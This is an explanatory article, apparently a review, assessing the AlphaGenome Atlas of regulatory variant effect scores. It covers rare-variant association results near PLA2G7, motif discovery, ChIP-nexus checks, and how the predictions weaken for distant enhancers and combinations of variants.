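The 1% cutoff is a compromise between letting in harmless variants and discarding active ones. Using one cutoff across the genome also assumes that a given score means much the same everywhere. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) disputes this for AlphaGenome's raw effect scores.

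### Four variants near *PLA2G7*

The clearest example is a region in front of *PLA2G7*, a gene for an enzyme that circulates in the blood and that Google DeepMind describes as linked to ageing. Switzerland Omics gives the lowest P value that Hawkes obtained for the region with each filter. JARVIS is the AstraZeneca score for non-coding DNA:

| Filter | Rare variants in the group | Test with the lowest P value | P value |
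|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| AVI, top 1% | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The unfiltered result did not meet the study's significance threshold. Carriers of the four variants that passed the AVI filter had protein levels 1.73 SD below average.

The change of test is consistent with the dilution explanation. ACAT-O can detect a few active variants among hundreds, while a simple burden test needs a group in which most carriers are affected. A burden test on all 526 variants would probably have found nothing. If the other 522 variants had no effect and, on average, as many carriers each as the four, the z-score would fall from about 7.4 to 0.6.

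The effect and the P value also give a rough idea of how many people the result depends on. A P value of 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ corresponds to a z-score of about 7.4, so:

standard error ≈ 1.73 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 0.23 SD

number of carriers ≈ (1 ÷ 0.23)² ≈ 18

So the evidence comes from perhaps 18 of 54,189 people, or fewer if age, sex and common variants explain much of the normal variation in the protein. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about −1.3 to −2.2 SD. The true effect may be towards the weaker end, because researchers tend to pick out results that chance has inflated.

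Even so, the effect is large. In the 2025 protein study, variants expected to stop one copy of a gene from working lowered the protein by 1.80 SD on average, according to its supplementary information. This left about 47% of the usual amount in the blood. If *PLA2G7* is typical, the four variants nearly silence the copy of the gene next to them without changing its coding sequence.

The example doesn't show that the Atlas was needed to find the association. The JARVIS result of 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ would be significant even in a study with more than a billion tests, about ten times as many as in the 2025 study. The older filter may have been enough to find the association, depending on the threshold Hawkes used. AVI's advantage here was reducing the list to four variants, few enough to test individually in a laboratory.

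Google DeepMind's other example is *EGLN1*, whose protein helps cells sense oxygen. The protein marks HIF proteins for destruction when oxygen is plentiful. If oxygen runs low, the HIF proteins survive and switch on genes that help the body cope, including one that stimulates red blood cell production. Google DeepMind reports that Hawkes found regulatory variants that affect the amount of EGLN1 protein in the blood. The company gives no P value, effect size or number of variants, so this result is much harder to assess than the one for *PLA2G7*.

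### The 22% gain

The 22% refers to associations between a group of rare non-coding variants and the level of a protein, not to individual variants, genes or diseases. It is relative to the number of associations found without the Atlas masks. Switzerland Omics specifies that the associations are conditionally independent, meaning each remains significant after the analysis accounts for others nearby. Otherwise, a single strong signal could be counted several times because overlapping groups contain the same variant.

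Some of these associations could still come from a single known variant, so Hawkes also adjusted for individual low-frequency and rare variants known to affect protein levels. This left 241 associations, of which 177 (73%) came from Atlas masks.

Conventional masks alone might have found more than the other 64 associations. If conventional masks produce 100 associations and adding Atlas masks brings the total to 122, only 22 of the 122 (18%) depend on the Atlas. The much higher share of 73% has two possible explanations. The Atlas masks may often have given the strongest result for a region that conventional masks could also detect. They may also be better at finding effects that known single variants don't explain, so more of their associations would survive the adjustment.

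Another concern is that adding masks means running more tests, which produces more chance findings unless the threshold becomes stricter. Neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics explains how Hawkes corrected for the extra masks. The 2025 study's 123 million tests allow a rough check of how much this could matter:

| Number of tests | P value required | z-score required |
|---|---|---|
| 123 million | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.25 |
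| Twice as many | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.36 |
| Ten times as many | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.60 |

A full correction would therefore change the results little, and leaving it out would add few false discoveries. Another 123 million tests at the original threshold would produce 0.05 chance findings on average, whereas a gain of 22% means at least 40 or so extra associations, given that 241 remained after the final adjustment. The extra tests alone are unlikely to explain the gain if the P values are accurate. P values can be too low when a group has very few carriers and one or two of them have extreme protein levels for an unrelated reason.

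Extra masks also give each real effect another chance to pass the threshold. Researchers could measure how much of the gain is specific to the Atlas by adding the same number of masks based on another score, such as CADD or GPN-Star. If those masks also produced about 20% more associations, most of the gain would be due to stricter filtering in general. The *PLA2G7* comparison with JARVIS is a test of this kind, but it covers only one region.

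Gains of this size are not unusual when researchers make better use of variant scores. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* describes a method that learns how much weight to give each of several scores, and reports 10.2% more associations with blood traits. That method tests whole genes, and its gain is measured against a different baseline, so the two percentages don't show which approach is better.

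With the Atlas masks, fewer of the associations came from ACAT-V and more came from burden tests and SKAT. The Atlas team interprets this as a sign that its masks contain a higher proportion of active variants, which is plausible, and *PLA2G7* follows the same pattern. But any strict filter would tend to cause this shift, because a small group of variants can produce a significant result only if a good share of its carriers are affected. The number of new associations is better evidence that the filter works.

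### Body mass index

Hawkes also used the Atlas to study body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. He started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank and focused on the 1% with the highest predicted impact. Google DeepMind reports that he identified 19 regions of the genome this way.

Genetic effects on body mass index are harder to detect than effects on a blood protein. Many genes influence body mass index, along with diet and exercise, so a variant in any one region usually has a small effect. At a z-score of 6.25, a study needs 14 carriers to detect an effect of 1.73 SD on a protein, but nearly 1,000 to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on body mass index, which is about 3 kilograms for someone of average height. UK Biobank can help because it has recorded the height and weight of nearly all its participants, not just the 54,000 with protein measurements.

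Neither Google DeepMind nor the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions that could link to disease* reports the number of participants in this analysis, the significance threshold or any attempt to replicate the result. Neither reports how many regions the analysis finds without the Atlas filter, so it is unclear how much the filter helped in finding the 19 regions.

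*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and fuller analysis from the same group, searched for associations with height, body mass index and waist-to-hip ratio in 447,461 UK Biobank participants, then checked them in 225,515 participants of All of Us. The 19 regions could be checked the same way. Until someone does that, they are best treated as candidates. Google DeepMind says only that they could help direct further research.

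Google DeepMind also does not name any genes in these regions. Identifying them may take a lot of work, because a regulatory region does not always control the nearest gene. For example, the best-known obesity region is inside the gene *FTO*, but its variants appear to act at least partly through *IRX3*, a gene about half a million letters away. With a blood protein, by contrast, researchers know in advance which gene to suspect.

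### From an association to a mechanism

The *PLA2G7* result is good evidence that AVI can pick out relevant variants. If the signal in that region came mainly from one variant, four variants chosen at random from the 526 would include it less than 1% of the time. Random filtering would normally weaken an association, but filtering with AVI made this one much stronger. The 22% gain suggests that this also happened in other regions.

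An aggregate test cannot by itself identify which variants affect a protein's abundance, because its result applies to the group. Google DeepMind therefore claims more than such a test alone can show when it says that the analysis let Hawkes "pinpoint specific regulatory variants driving the abundance" of proteins. One of the four *PLA2G7* variants may have most of the 18 or so carriers and produce nearly all of the signal, while the others have no effect. With so few carriers, testing each variant separately might not show which ones matter.

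The responsible variant may not be in the group, because people can inherit a harmless variant in front of the gene together with a damaging one inside it. Gayoso and colleagues point out that studies relating people's variants to molecular measurements do not clearly separate the two. Hawkes's adjustments account for nearby associations and known single variants, but may miss a variant too rare to have been linked to the protein before.

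Even if one of the four variants lowers the protein level, the association doesn't show how. The variant might prevent a transcription factor from binding, make the DNA less accessible or alter the RNA. A blood measurement also doesn't show which cells made less of the protein. Switzerland Omics concludes that the associations show the scores are useful for genetic discovery but do not directly confirm the predicted mechanism of any variant.

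They also don't show how much AlphaGenome contributed compared with AVI's conservation inputs. Hawkes used some masks based on AlphaGenome's predictions alone and others based on AVI. Comparing both with masks based only on conservation would show whether AlphaGenome's predictions add anything beyond conservation.

A variant can be associated with a disease without contributing to it. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (Friman, 2026) describes laboratory tests of more than 4,800 variants that earlier studies had associated with severe COVID-19. In a lung cell line, 166 of the variants lay in sequences that could activate a gene, and the activity depended on the allele for only 29 of those. Most of the rest were probably associated with the disease only because they are inherited alongside a variant that contributes to it, although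 some may act only in other cells or in their natural place in the chromosome. The four *PLA2G7* variants should be more likely to have an effect of their own, because the AVI filter had already removed more than 99% of the candidates.

For *PLA2G7*, a first check would require no laboratory work, because the effect scores in the Atlas, unlike AVI, predict whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. If AlphaGenome is right about the mechanism, it should predict lower *PLA2G7* expression for the variants responsible, especially in macrophages, which make much of this enzyme. Researchers could then introduce each of the four variants separately into macrophages, measure the gene's RNA, and test whether the predicted transcription factor binds less strongly. If a variant lowered the RNA but didn't change that binding, AVI would have selected a real regulatory variant for which AlphaGenome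 had predicted the wrong mechanism.

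## The map of recurring DNA sequences that control genes

To test whether one of the *PLA2G7* variants weakens a transcription factor's binding, a researcher first needs to know which factor to test. The effect scores can suggest candidates, as can the Atlas's map of more than 2,500 motifs, or recurring DNA patterns. If a variant falls inside a known motif, the motif often indicates which factor or family of related factors binds there.

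### How a transcription factor recognises its sites

A transcription factor typically touches only 6 to 12 letters of the DNA it binds. It binds most strongly to certain sequences but can still bind when some letters differ, so its motif describes a group of similar sequences. Geneticists usually write a motif as a position weight matrix, which has a weight for each letter at each position.

Suppose that an invented factor recognises four letters, and that researchers have found 16 of its binding sites. They line up the sites and count the letters:

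| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| G | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 13 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

They then compare each count with what they would expect if all four letters were equally common:

weight = log₂(share of sites with this letter ÷ 0.25)

A letter found in 13 of the 16 sites has a weight of 1.7, one found in 7 has 0.8, and one found in a single site has −2.0. The score of a sequence is the sum of its weights:

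TGAC: 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.7 + 0.8 = 5.9

TCAC: 1.7 − 2.0 + 1.7 + 0.8 = 2.2

TGAT: 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.7 + 0.8 = 5.9

A score of 5.9 means that the sequence is about 60 (2^5.9) times as common among binding sites as in random DNA. An SNV that changes the G to a C lowers this ratio to about 5, but one that changes the final C to a T leaves it unchanged, so an SNV can lie inside a binding site without weakening it.

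Searching with a matrix alone finds far too many sites, since a given eight-letter sequence occurs by chance about 95,000 times in the human genome, counting both strands. In any one cell type, a factor usually binds only a small fraction of the sequences that match its motif, because much of the DNA is tightly packed and many factors need a partner protein next to them.

### From predicted effects to motifs

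AlphaGenome's predictions can help separate the matches that matter from the rest, because they take the surrounding DNA into account. If a transcription factor's binding site keeps a stretch of DNA open, changing a letter in the site should lower the predicted accessibility. Changing a letter outside it should do little. A common way to summarise this is to give each letter of the reference sequence a contribution score:

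contribution = −(sum of the effect scores of the three possible changes ÷ 3)

In this invented example, the effect scores are for accessibility in one type of cell:

| Reference letter | Change to A | Change to C | Change to G | Change to T | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| T | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | – | 1.0 |
| G | −1.2 | −1.3 | – | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| A | – | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
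| C | −0.6 | – | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| G | 0.1 | −0.1 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The letters TGAC stand out from their neighbours. A letter's contribution can also be negative. If changing a letter raises a gene's predicted activity, the original letter was probably helping to reduce that activity.

The next step is to find which of these stretches resemble each other. *Detecting and Clustering Seqlets with Modisco*, a tutorial from the biotechnology company Genentech, explains how a widely used program does this. Modisco first picks out short stretches with high contributions, called seqlets, and then groups similar ones. A program for this task has to consider both DNA chains, since a site that reads TGAC on one chain reads GTCA on the other. Lining up the seqlets in a group and counting their letters produces a matrix like the one above, even if no one knew the binding sites beforehand.

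Agentpedia reports that the Atlas team derived its motifs from contribution scores based on in silico mutagenesis, which Modisco can take as input. Neither Agentpedia nor Google DeepMind's announcement names the algorithm that grouped the sequences or the one that located each motif across the genome. A search for motif locations can use the contribution scores as well as the DNA letters, which would exclude many chance matches.

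Some members of the team had used this general approach before. In 2021, the Stowers Institute's *Explainable AI for decoding genome biology* announced BPNet, a neural network that researchers in Kansas City, Stanford and Munich had trained on high-resolution binding experiments. They then analysed the network to find the sequence patterns it relied on. Žiga Avsec, now Google DeepMind's genomics lead, worked on BPNet with Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute, who later analysed the Atlas motifs. BPNet covered only a few transcription factors in one type of mouse cell.

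Changing one letter at a time can miss sites that can substitute for each other. If an enhancer contains two copies of a site and either is enough to keep it active, no single change will have much effect, so both copies will have low contributions. The method also cannot find sites that AlphaGenome has not learned to recognise. A stretch of DNA without a motif on the map may therefore still contain a binding site.

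### What the labels mean

The Atlas has more motifs than humans have transcription factors, which number about 1,600. The counts can differ because one factor can recognise several patterns, and two factors that bind side by side can produce a combined pattern. Some motifs may have nothing to do with transcription factors, since Google DeepMind describes binding sites as only one example of what motifs can reveal.

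Related factors can also share a motif. FOXA1, which binds the cancer-associated region on chromosome 8, has two close relatives that recognise nearly the same sequence. The ETS family has more than two dozen members that bind similar sequences. A motif may therefore identify only a family of factors, and researchers then have to check which of its members the cell produces.

According to Agentpedia, the Atlas labels motifs by their function in each cell type, as activating genes, repressing them or changing the accessibility of DNA. AlphaGenome can help distinguish these functions because it predicts accessibility and gene activity separately. In principle, the contributions to the two predictions would follow these patterns:

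| Function of the site | Contribution to accessibility | Contribution to gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| Opens DNA and activates a gene | Positive | Positive |
| Opens DNA only | Positive | Near zero |
| Represses a gene but leaves DNA open | Near zero or positive | Negative |
| Represses a gene and closes DNA | Negative | Negative |

The labels need to be specific to a cell type because a site does nothing if the cell lacks the protein that binds it. For example, the repressor REST keeps many neuronal genes switched off in other tissues, but mature neurons make little of it. A REST site can therefore help keep a gene off in a liver cell but have almost no effect in a neuron.

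These labels are more credible for comparing very different cells, such as liver cells and neurons, than for comparing two similar kinds of immune cell. Gayoso and colleagues note that models before AlphaGenome 2 had difficulty distinguishing related cell states.

### Repressors that leave DNA open

Zeitlinger and Weilert used the motifs to sort transcription factors by what they do in different cell types. According to Google DeepMind, they separated factors that only change DNA accessibility from those that can also switch genes on or off. Kahn says one group they identified consists of repressors that leave DNA accessible but prevent a gene from switching on.

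This group matters because researchers often use open DNA as a sign that an enhancer or promoter is active. At a site for one of these repressors, the DNA is open even though the protein there is keeping a gene off. A variant that destroys the site could switch the gene on without changing accessibility much, so someone who looked only at the accessibility scores would miss the effect. The gene expression scores might show it.

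Neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn reports how many factors fell into each group or how often the classification agreed with earlier experiments on the same factors. The main risk is that AlphaGenome may attribute to one motif effects caused by neighbouring motifs. Suppose factor A opens DNA, factor B activates genes, and their sites nearly always occur together. A model trained on the reference genome has few examples of either site alone, so it may attribute part of B's effect to A. Researchers could check this by mutating each site separately in living cells and measuring DNA accessibility and gene activity.

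The analysis is also not an independent test of the Atlas. Zeitlinger and Weilert co-authored the Atlas paper, and Stowers Institute researchers provided biological expertise and feedback during the Atlas's development, according to the institute's *Stowers News*.

### Checking binding sites with ChIP-nexus

The Atlas team also ran laboratory experiments on three transcription factors using ChIP-nexus, a method that shows where a protein binds to DNA with close to single-letter precision. Zeitlinger's laboratory introduced the method in 2015.

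Researchers use a chemical to fix proteins to the DNA in cells and then break the DNA into fragments. They pull out the fragments attached to the chosen factor, using an antibody that recognises it. An enzyme then trims each DNA chain from one end until the protein blocks it. Sequencing the trimmed fragments shows where the enzyme stopped. At an occupied site, the stopping points pile up on either side of the protein, on opposite chains, in a pattern called a footprint.

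The usual method, ChIP-seq, leaves out the trimming. It can show that a factor binds somewhere within a stretch of perhaps a few hundred letters, which may contain several possible sites. AlphaGenome's own binding predictions are also coarse, at 128 letters per block. The motif map has to place each site much more precisely, so ChIP-nexus is a useful check on it.

Switzerland Omics reports that the team found footprints at predicted sites and that some effects were specific to a cell type. A footprint at the right position is good evidence that the factor binds there. A footprint that appears in one cell type but not another, as the map predicts, also supports the cell-type labels.

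The strength of this evidence depends on details that Switzerland Omics does not give, including the names of the three factors, the share of predicted sites with a footprint and the size of the differences between cell types. The share is particularly important because researchers often average footprints over hundreds or thousands of sites. If a factor bound only 30% of the predicted sites, the average could still show a clear but weaker footprint. A demanding test would compare predicted sites with other sequences that match the same motif but have contributions near zero. If the map is accurate, footprints should be common at the predicted sites and rare at the others.

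Even a perfect ChIP-nexus result would confirm only part of what the Atlas predicts about a motif, because the method measures binding, and a bound factor may activate a gene, repress it or have no noticeable effect. Testing the labels requires separate experiments that disrupt the sites and measure what happens to nearby genes.

Three transcription factors are also about 0.2% of those encoded in the human genome. Zeitlinger told Kahn that four decades of experiments had validated only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. She was probably referring mainly to individual sites, because existing databases already list binding patterns for most human transcription factors. She said that mapping thousands of sites without the Atlas "would not have been possible" because the experiments are so laborious. Because so few experiments have been done, nobody knows how many of the predicted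 sites are real, and the map is most useful for choosing which ones to test.

### Using a motif to interpret a variant

Suppose a patient has an SNV that changes TGAC to TCAC in the invented factor's site, which the Atlas labels as repressing a gene in macrophages without closing the DNA. The matrix score falls from 5.9 to 2.2, so the factor should bind less often and the gene should become more active, with little change in DNA accessibility. If the macrophage effect scores show this combination, the researcher has a specific explanation to test. If they show lower gene activity, either the label is wrong for this site or the variant acts in some other way.

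Agreement between the label and the effect scores is weak evidence, because both come from AlphaGenome and can share the same error, so evidence from outside the model is more valuable. The researcher can check whether macrophages make the factor, whether binding experiments have found it at this position, and whether its known motif strongly favors the letter that changed. An experiment on edited macrophages could then measure the factor's binding and the gene's RNA.

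The map covers only the reference genome, so it doesn't show binding sites that a variant creates. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, for example, describes a MYB site near *TAL1* that appears only in the mutated sequence. The Atlas's effect scores can still show that an SNV increases activity at a previously silent position. To find out which factor is responsible, a researcher has to compare the new sequence with the collection of motifs or run AlphaGenome on it again, changing one letter at a time.

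## Where the predictions are weak

AlphaGenome predicts the effects of some kinds of variant much better than others. Žiga Avsec told Kahn that it works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. He said the predictions are accurate enough to guide further experiments, but that researchers should not treat them as "the universal truth".

Avsec also said that the Atlas is less accurate overall than AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, and Scientific American calls it "far less accurate" than the AlphaFold Database. Neither gives a figure, and it would be hard to define one, because AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein while AlphaGenome predicts thousands of different measurements. Still, biologists who are used to relying on AlphaFold structures should be more sceptical of an Atlas score.

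Kahn mentions two more limitations from the Atlas paper. The training data has gaps, and AlphaGenome has little ability to capture indirect effects, which occur when a variant changes the amount of a regulatory protein. If a variant halves the production of REST, the repressor that keeps neuronal genes switched off in other tissues, AlphaGenome may correctly predict the drop in REST's own RNA. But most of the genes REST controls are on other chromosomes, outside the million letters the model takes in, so the Atlas has no scores for the effects on them.

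### Scores that shrink with distance

The predictions for enhancers are weak partly because of distance. In Google DeepMind's tests on variants from GTEx, accuracy fell as variants got farther from the gene (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). A July 2026 preprint by a researcher not affiliated with Google DeepMind, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, examined whether the size of the scores also depends on distance.

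The preprint uses published reporter assays of 15 promoters and enhancers. In a reporter assay, researchers attach a piece of regulatory DNA to a gene whose RNA is easy to measure, put both into cells and see how active the gene becomes. The laboratories had done this for every possible SNV in each element. The author calculated AlphaGenome's expression scores for the same 20,549 variants and compared how widely the predicted and measured effects varied:

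spread ratio = spread of predicted effects ÷ spread of measured effects

If the predictions had the right scale, the ratio of predicted to measured spread would be 1. For the promoter of *HBB*, a haemoglobin gene, the spread was 0.687 in the predictions and 0.119 in the measurements, a ratio of about 5.8. For an enhancer 123,000 letters from the gene *SORT1*, the figures were 0.008 and 0.237, a ratio of 0.03.

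| Distance from the start of the gene | Elements | Median spread ratio | Median correlation within an element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Just under 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

AlphaGenome's scores were typically too large in promoters and far too small in distant enhancers. The exact ratios of predicted to measured effect are uncertain because only five of the elements were distant enhancers, but across all 15 elements the ratio had a strong negative rank correlation with distance (−0.80).

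The assay could explain part of this trend. It places each enhancer close to the reporter gene, however far the enhancer is from the gene it controls in the genome. If an enhancer has less influence on a gene 123,000 letters away than on one next to it, AlphaGenome's predicted effects should be smaller than those the assay measured. The preprint attributes the whole difference to model error, but these data are not enough to show that.

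The last column of the table shows how well AlphaGenome ranked the variants within each element, where distance is nearly constant. In the distant enhancers, the ranking was only slightly better than random. Rescaling cannot solve this problem, because multiplying all of an enhancer's scores by ten would correct their size but leave their order unchanged.

Other scores, such as accessibility, may be more useful for these enhancers. The author also scored 4,800 control variants around 12 genes. The spread of expression scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread of accessibility scores fell only about twofold. Accessibility is a local effect, so the model can predict it without predicting how the enhancer influences a distant gene.

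Experiments that switch off enhancers in their normal position in the genome avoid the main weakness of reporter assays. Google DeepMind tested AlphaGenome on such data and found that it underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers, so the problem is not just an artefact of the reporter assay. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* had combined the test data from three published screens in K562, a leukaemia cell line. K562 is one of the most thoroughly studied human cell lines, and AlphaGenome may do worse in cells with less training data.

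*CRISPRi screening in cultured human astrocytes uncovers distal enhancers controlling genes dysregulated* describes an experiment in astrocytes, a type of brain cell, that switched off 979 candidate enhancers located between genes. Of the links it found between an enhancer and a gene, 24% spanned at least 200,000 letters, well into the range where AlphaGenome has difficulty. In 29% of the links, the enhancer skipped at least one active gene to control another further away, so it isn't safe to assume instead that an enhancer controls the nearest gene.

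### One cutoff for the whole genome

A variant's distance from the gene it affects matters more in a catalogue than in a study of a single gene. Researchers searching the whole genome usually pick a cutoff and keep every variant above it, so they will miss variants in distant enhancers if their scores are too small. This isn't a problem when comparing variants in one promoter, because only their order matters.

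*Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals*, a study of mutations that people acquire during their lives, used such a cutoff. It counted a mutation as functional if AlphaGenome predicted a change of more than 0.2 on the log₂ scale, or about 15%, in any gene within a million letters. This cutoff equals 0.14 in natural logarithms, which the July preprint uses. Most variants in the *HBB* promoter would probably pass, because the cutoff is a fifth of the predicted spread there, but almost none would pass in the *SORT1* enhancer, where it is 17 times the predicted spread. This comparison is rough because the two studies combine tracks differently.

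Google DeepMind does not recommend a cutoff. A member of its team told users on the company's forum that the right calibration might differ between classes of variants and between modalities. Converting the scores to quantiles does not remove the problem, because the conversion keeps the order of scores within each track. If a distant variant's expression score is too small, its quantile score will also be too low.

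When the July preprint pooled the variants from all 15 elements and ranked them by the size of their scores, the auROC for finding those with a measurable effect was only about 0.56. Mislabeled variants may explain some of this failure. The preprint counted a variant as functional if its measured effect had a P value below 0.05, a threshold that about one in twenty inactive variants would meet by chance.

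The preprint also gives C228T, a well-known cancer mutation in the *TERT* promoter, as an example of a poor ranking. It had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in brain tumour cells, but AlphaGenome ranked it 14th. This seems fairly good for a search tool, since 14th is in the top 2% and AlphaGenome predicted the direction of the effect correctly.

Strong variants in distant enhancers can also stand out. One G-to-T SNV in the *SORT1* enhancer is associated with LDL cholesterol. *Paper2Agent* (2025), which describes an AI agent that runs AlphaGenome, reports a quantile score of 0.9998 for the variant's effect on *SORT1* expression in the liver. The scores for two other nearby genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*, are slightly higher. The agent nevertheless chose *SORT1* as the gene most likely to affect cholesterol, while Google DeepMind's paper had emphasised the other two. GTEx data link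 the variant to the expression of *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*, so the predictions may be right for all three genes, but we cannot tell from them which gene matters for cholesterol.

### Tests in neurons, lung cells and a blood cell line

Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, tested far more variants. They ran a reporter assay on 38,968 SNVs from gnomAD in human neurons grown from stem cells. Only 1,018 of the variants (2.6%) changed the activity of the surrounding DNA. They then checked how well several programs could pick these out:

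| Program | auROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on the same type of neuron | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder, with extra training on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 |

AlphaGenome did no better than the much older Enformer, and both were close to chance. The scoring method probably disadvantaged AlphaGenome. Salomon and colleagues averaged the predicted changes over all cell types, which can hide an effect that occurs only in neurons. According to the July preprint, the developers advise against averaging across tracks for this reason.

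Variants also seem harder to predict when the surrounding enhancer is weak. Among the elements that differed from scrambled DNA, AlphaGenome and Enformer had an auROC of about 0.72 in the most active quarter and 0.55 in the least active quarter.

Friman's study of COVID-19 variants found the same weakness in a lung cell line. Of the 29 variants whose two alleles differed in activity, AlphaGenome predicted a clear change in accessibility, histone marks or transcription start for only nine. It got the direction right for all nine. The nine included both increases and decreases, so always guessing one direction would have done worse.

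AlphaGenome may have been right to predict no change for some of the other 20. The assay tests DNA on small rings outside the chromosomes, where a sequence can be active even if it is silent in its natural place. Only six of the 29 variants lay in DNA that showed signs of activity in the cells' own chromosomes.

Editing the chromosome itself is a better test, but researchers have tested few regulatory variants this way so far. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaGenome to score variants in and around *RHD*, the gene behind the Rh-positive and Rh-negative blood groups, and edited two of them in K562 cells. AlphaGenome had predicted a large drop in the gene's activity for one variant and a small drop for the other. Both edits lowered the amount of *RHD* RNA, and the edit with the larger predicted effect caused the larger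 drop in the protein on the cell surface.

This is encouraging because the experiment followed the effect all the way to the protein. But a random guess would put two variants in the right order half the time. The editing tool also changed other letters near the first variant, and AlphaGenome had predicted that those changes would lower expression too, so the drop can't all be attributed to the first variant. Both variants lie within about 40 letters of the start of the gene, where AlphaGenome performs best, so the experiment provides no evidence about distant enhancers.

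### Whether AVI can correct for distance

AVI might partly correct the distance problem, because expression is only one of its ten AlphaGenome inputs. A variant in a distant enhancer can have a tiny expression score but large scores for accessibility and transcription factor binding, and AVI could learn to give those inputs more weight. However, none of its 18 inputs is the distance to a gene, so it cannot learn directly that a small expression score means more for a distant variant than for one in a promoter.

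The training labels are another obstacle. AVI learns from allele frequency, so training rewards it for recognising distant regulatory variants only if natural selection keeps them rare. In Salomon and colleagues' assay, 2.1% of variants with an allele frequency above 5% changed activity, compared with 3.0% of variants recorded only once in gnomAD. This small difference may be exaggerated, because the team had selected many of the rare variants for their large predicted effects. Among randomly chosen variants recorded once, the share was 2.3%. Allele frequency was therefore a poor predictor of whether a variant had an effect that this assay could detect.

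AVI's labels may still suit their purpose, because a variant can change an enhancer's activity without harming anyone, and AVI is meant to rank such variants low. But someone looking for changes in gene regulation, harmful or not, can't rely on AVI to find what the expression scores miss, and would do better to search the accessibility and binding scores directly.

Researchers could find out how much AVI corrects the error by comparing its scores for disease-causing variants in promoters with its scores for those in distant enhancers. The enhancer group would be small because ClinVar contains few such variants.

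### What single changes to one genome leave out

The Atlas also leaves out many real differences between people, because each prediction covers only one change to the reference genome, either a single letter or a known insertion or deletion.

Friman's study shows how misleading this can be for neighbouring variants. It measured pairs of variants less than 100 letters apart, separately and together. One pair on chromosome 17 is only six letters apart. The activities are on a log₂ scale:

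| Variants present | Measured activity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.47 |
| First only | 1.66 |
| Second only | 1.51 |
| Both | 0.53 |

If the effects simply added up, the activity with both variants would be:

1.66 + 1.51 − 1.47 = 1.70

The measured value was 0.53, which means less than half the expected activity. The loss appears only when both variants are present. Europeans almost always inherit both or neither, but the Atlas scores each variant separately, so it has no score for the combination that many Europeans carry.

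Effects were roughly additive in nine of the 16 pairs with enough activity to analyse, so adding the separate scores often gives a reasonable estimate. Running AlphaGenome on the combined sequence may not help much with the other seven, since neither it nor a second model identified a binding site that could explain why their effects were not additive. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* describes a similar problem in enhancers with several cooperating binding sites, where removing one site at a time can make each seem less important than it is.

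Many people have a larger difference in the same part of chromosome 17, where a stretch of about 900,000 letters is reversed. The reversed version carries a lower risk of Parkinson's disease. Salomon and colleagues found that a G-to-A variant typical of this version nearly doubled the activity of the surrounding DNA. The Atlas scores the variant in the standard orientation, but its carriers usually have the reversed one, so the variant's distance from some genes in the region may be different in their DNA.

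People with recent African ancestry tend to differ from the reference genome at more places, so on average the stored predictions match their DNA less closely. It is unknown whether this makes the scores noticeably less accurate for them. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Cell Research*, lists combinations of variants in personal genomes among the model's important limitations.

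A proper test would give AlphaGenome the full sequences of many people and check whether it predicts whose genes are more active. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for DNA design, includes a smaller task of this type. At 114 places where two versions of a sequence exist, AlphaGenome must choose a nearby mutation that changes expression in one version but not in the other. This tests the influence of only a few nearby letters, while a person typically has a thousand or more differences per million letters.

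The Atlas omits large rearrangements, long repeats, and indels that no population study has recorded. Google DeepMind fixed a problem with AlphaGenome's indel predictions in July 2026, so indel scores that laboratories generated themselves before then may be affected.

Some cell states are missing from the training data as well. Most of the data came from untreated cells, so AlphaGenome may have no suitable track for a variant that acts only during an infection or at one stage of brain development. Its scores could then all be near zero even though the variant has a strong effect in the right cells. The catalogues of regulatory DNA have similar gaps. In Salomon and colleagues' experiment, less than 3% of the elements whose activity differed from that of scrambled DNA were listed for excitatory neurons in a leading catalogue.

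### Working with imperfect scores

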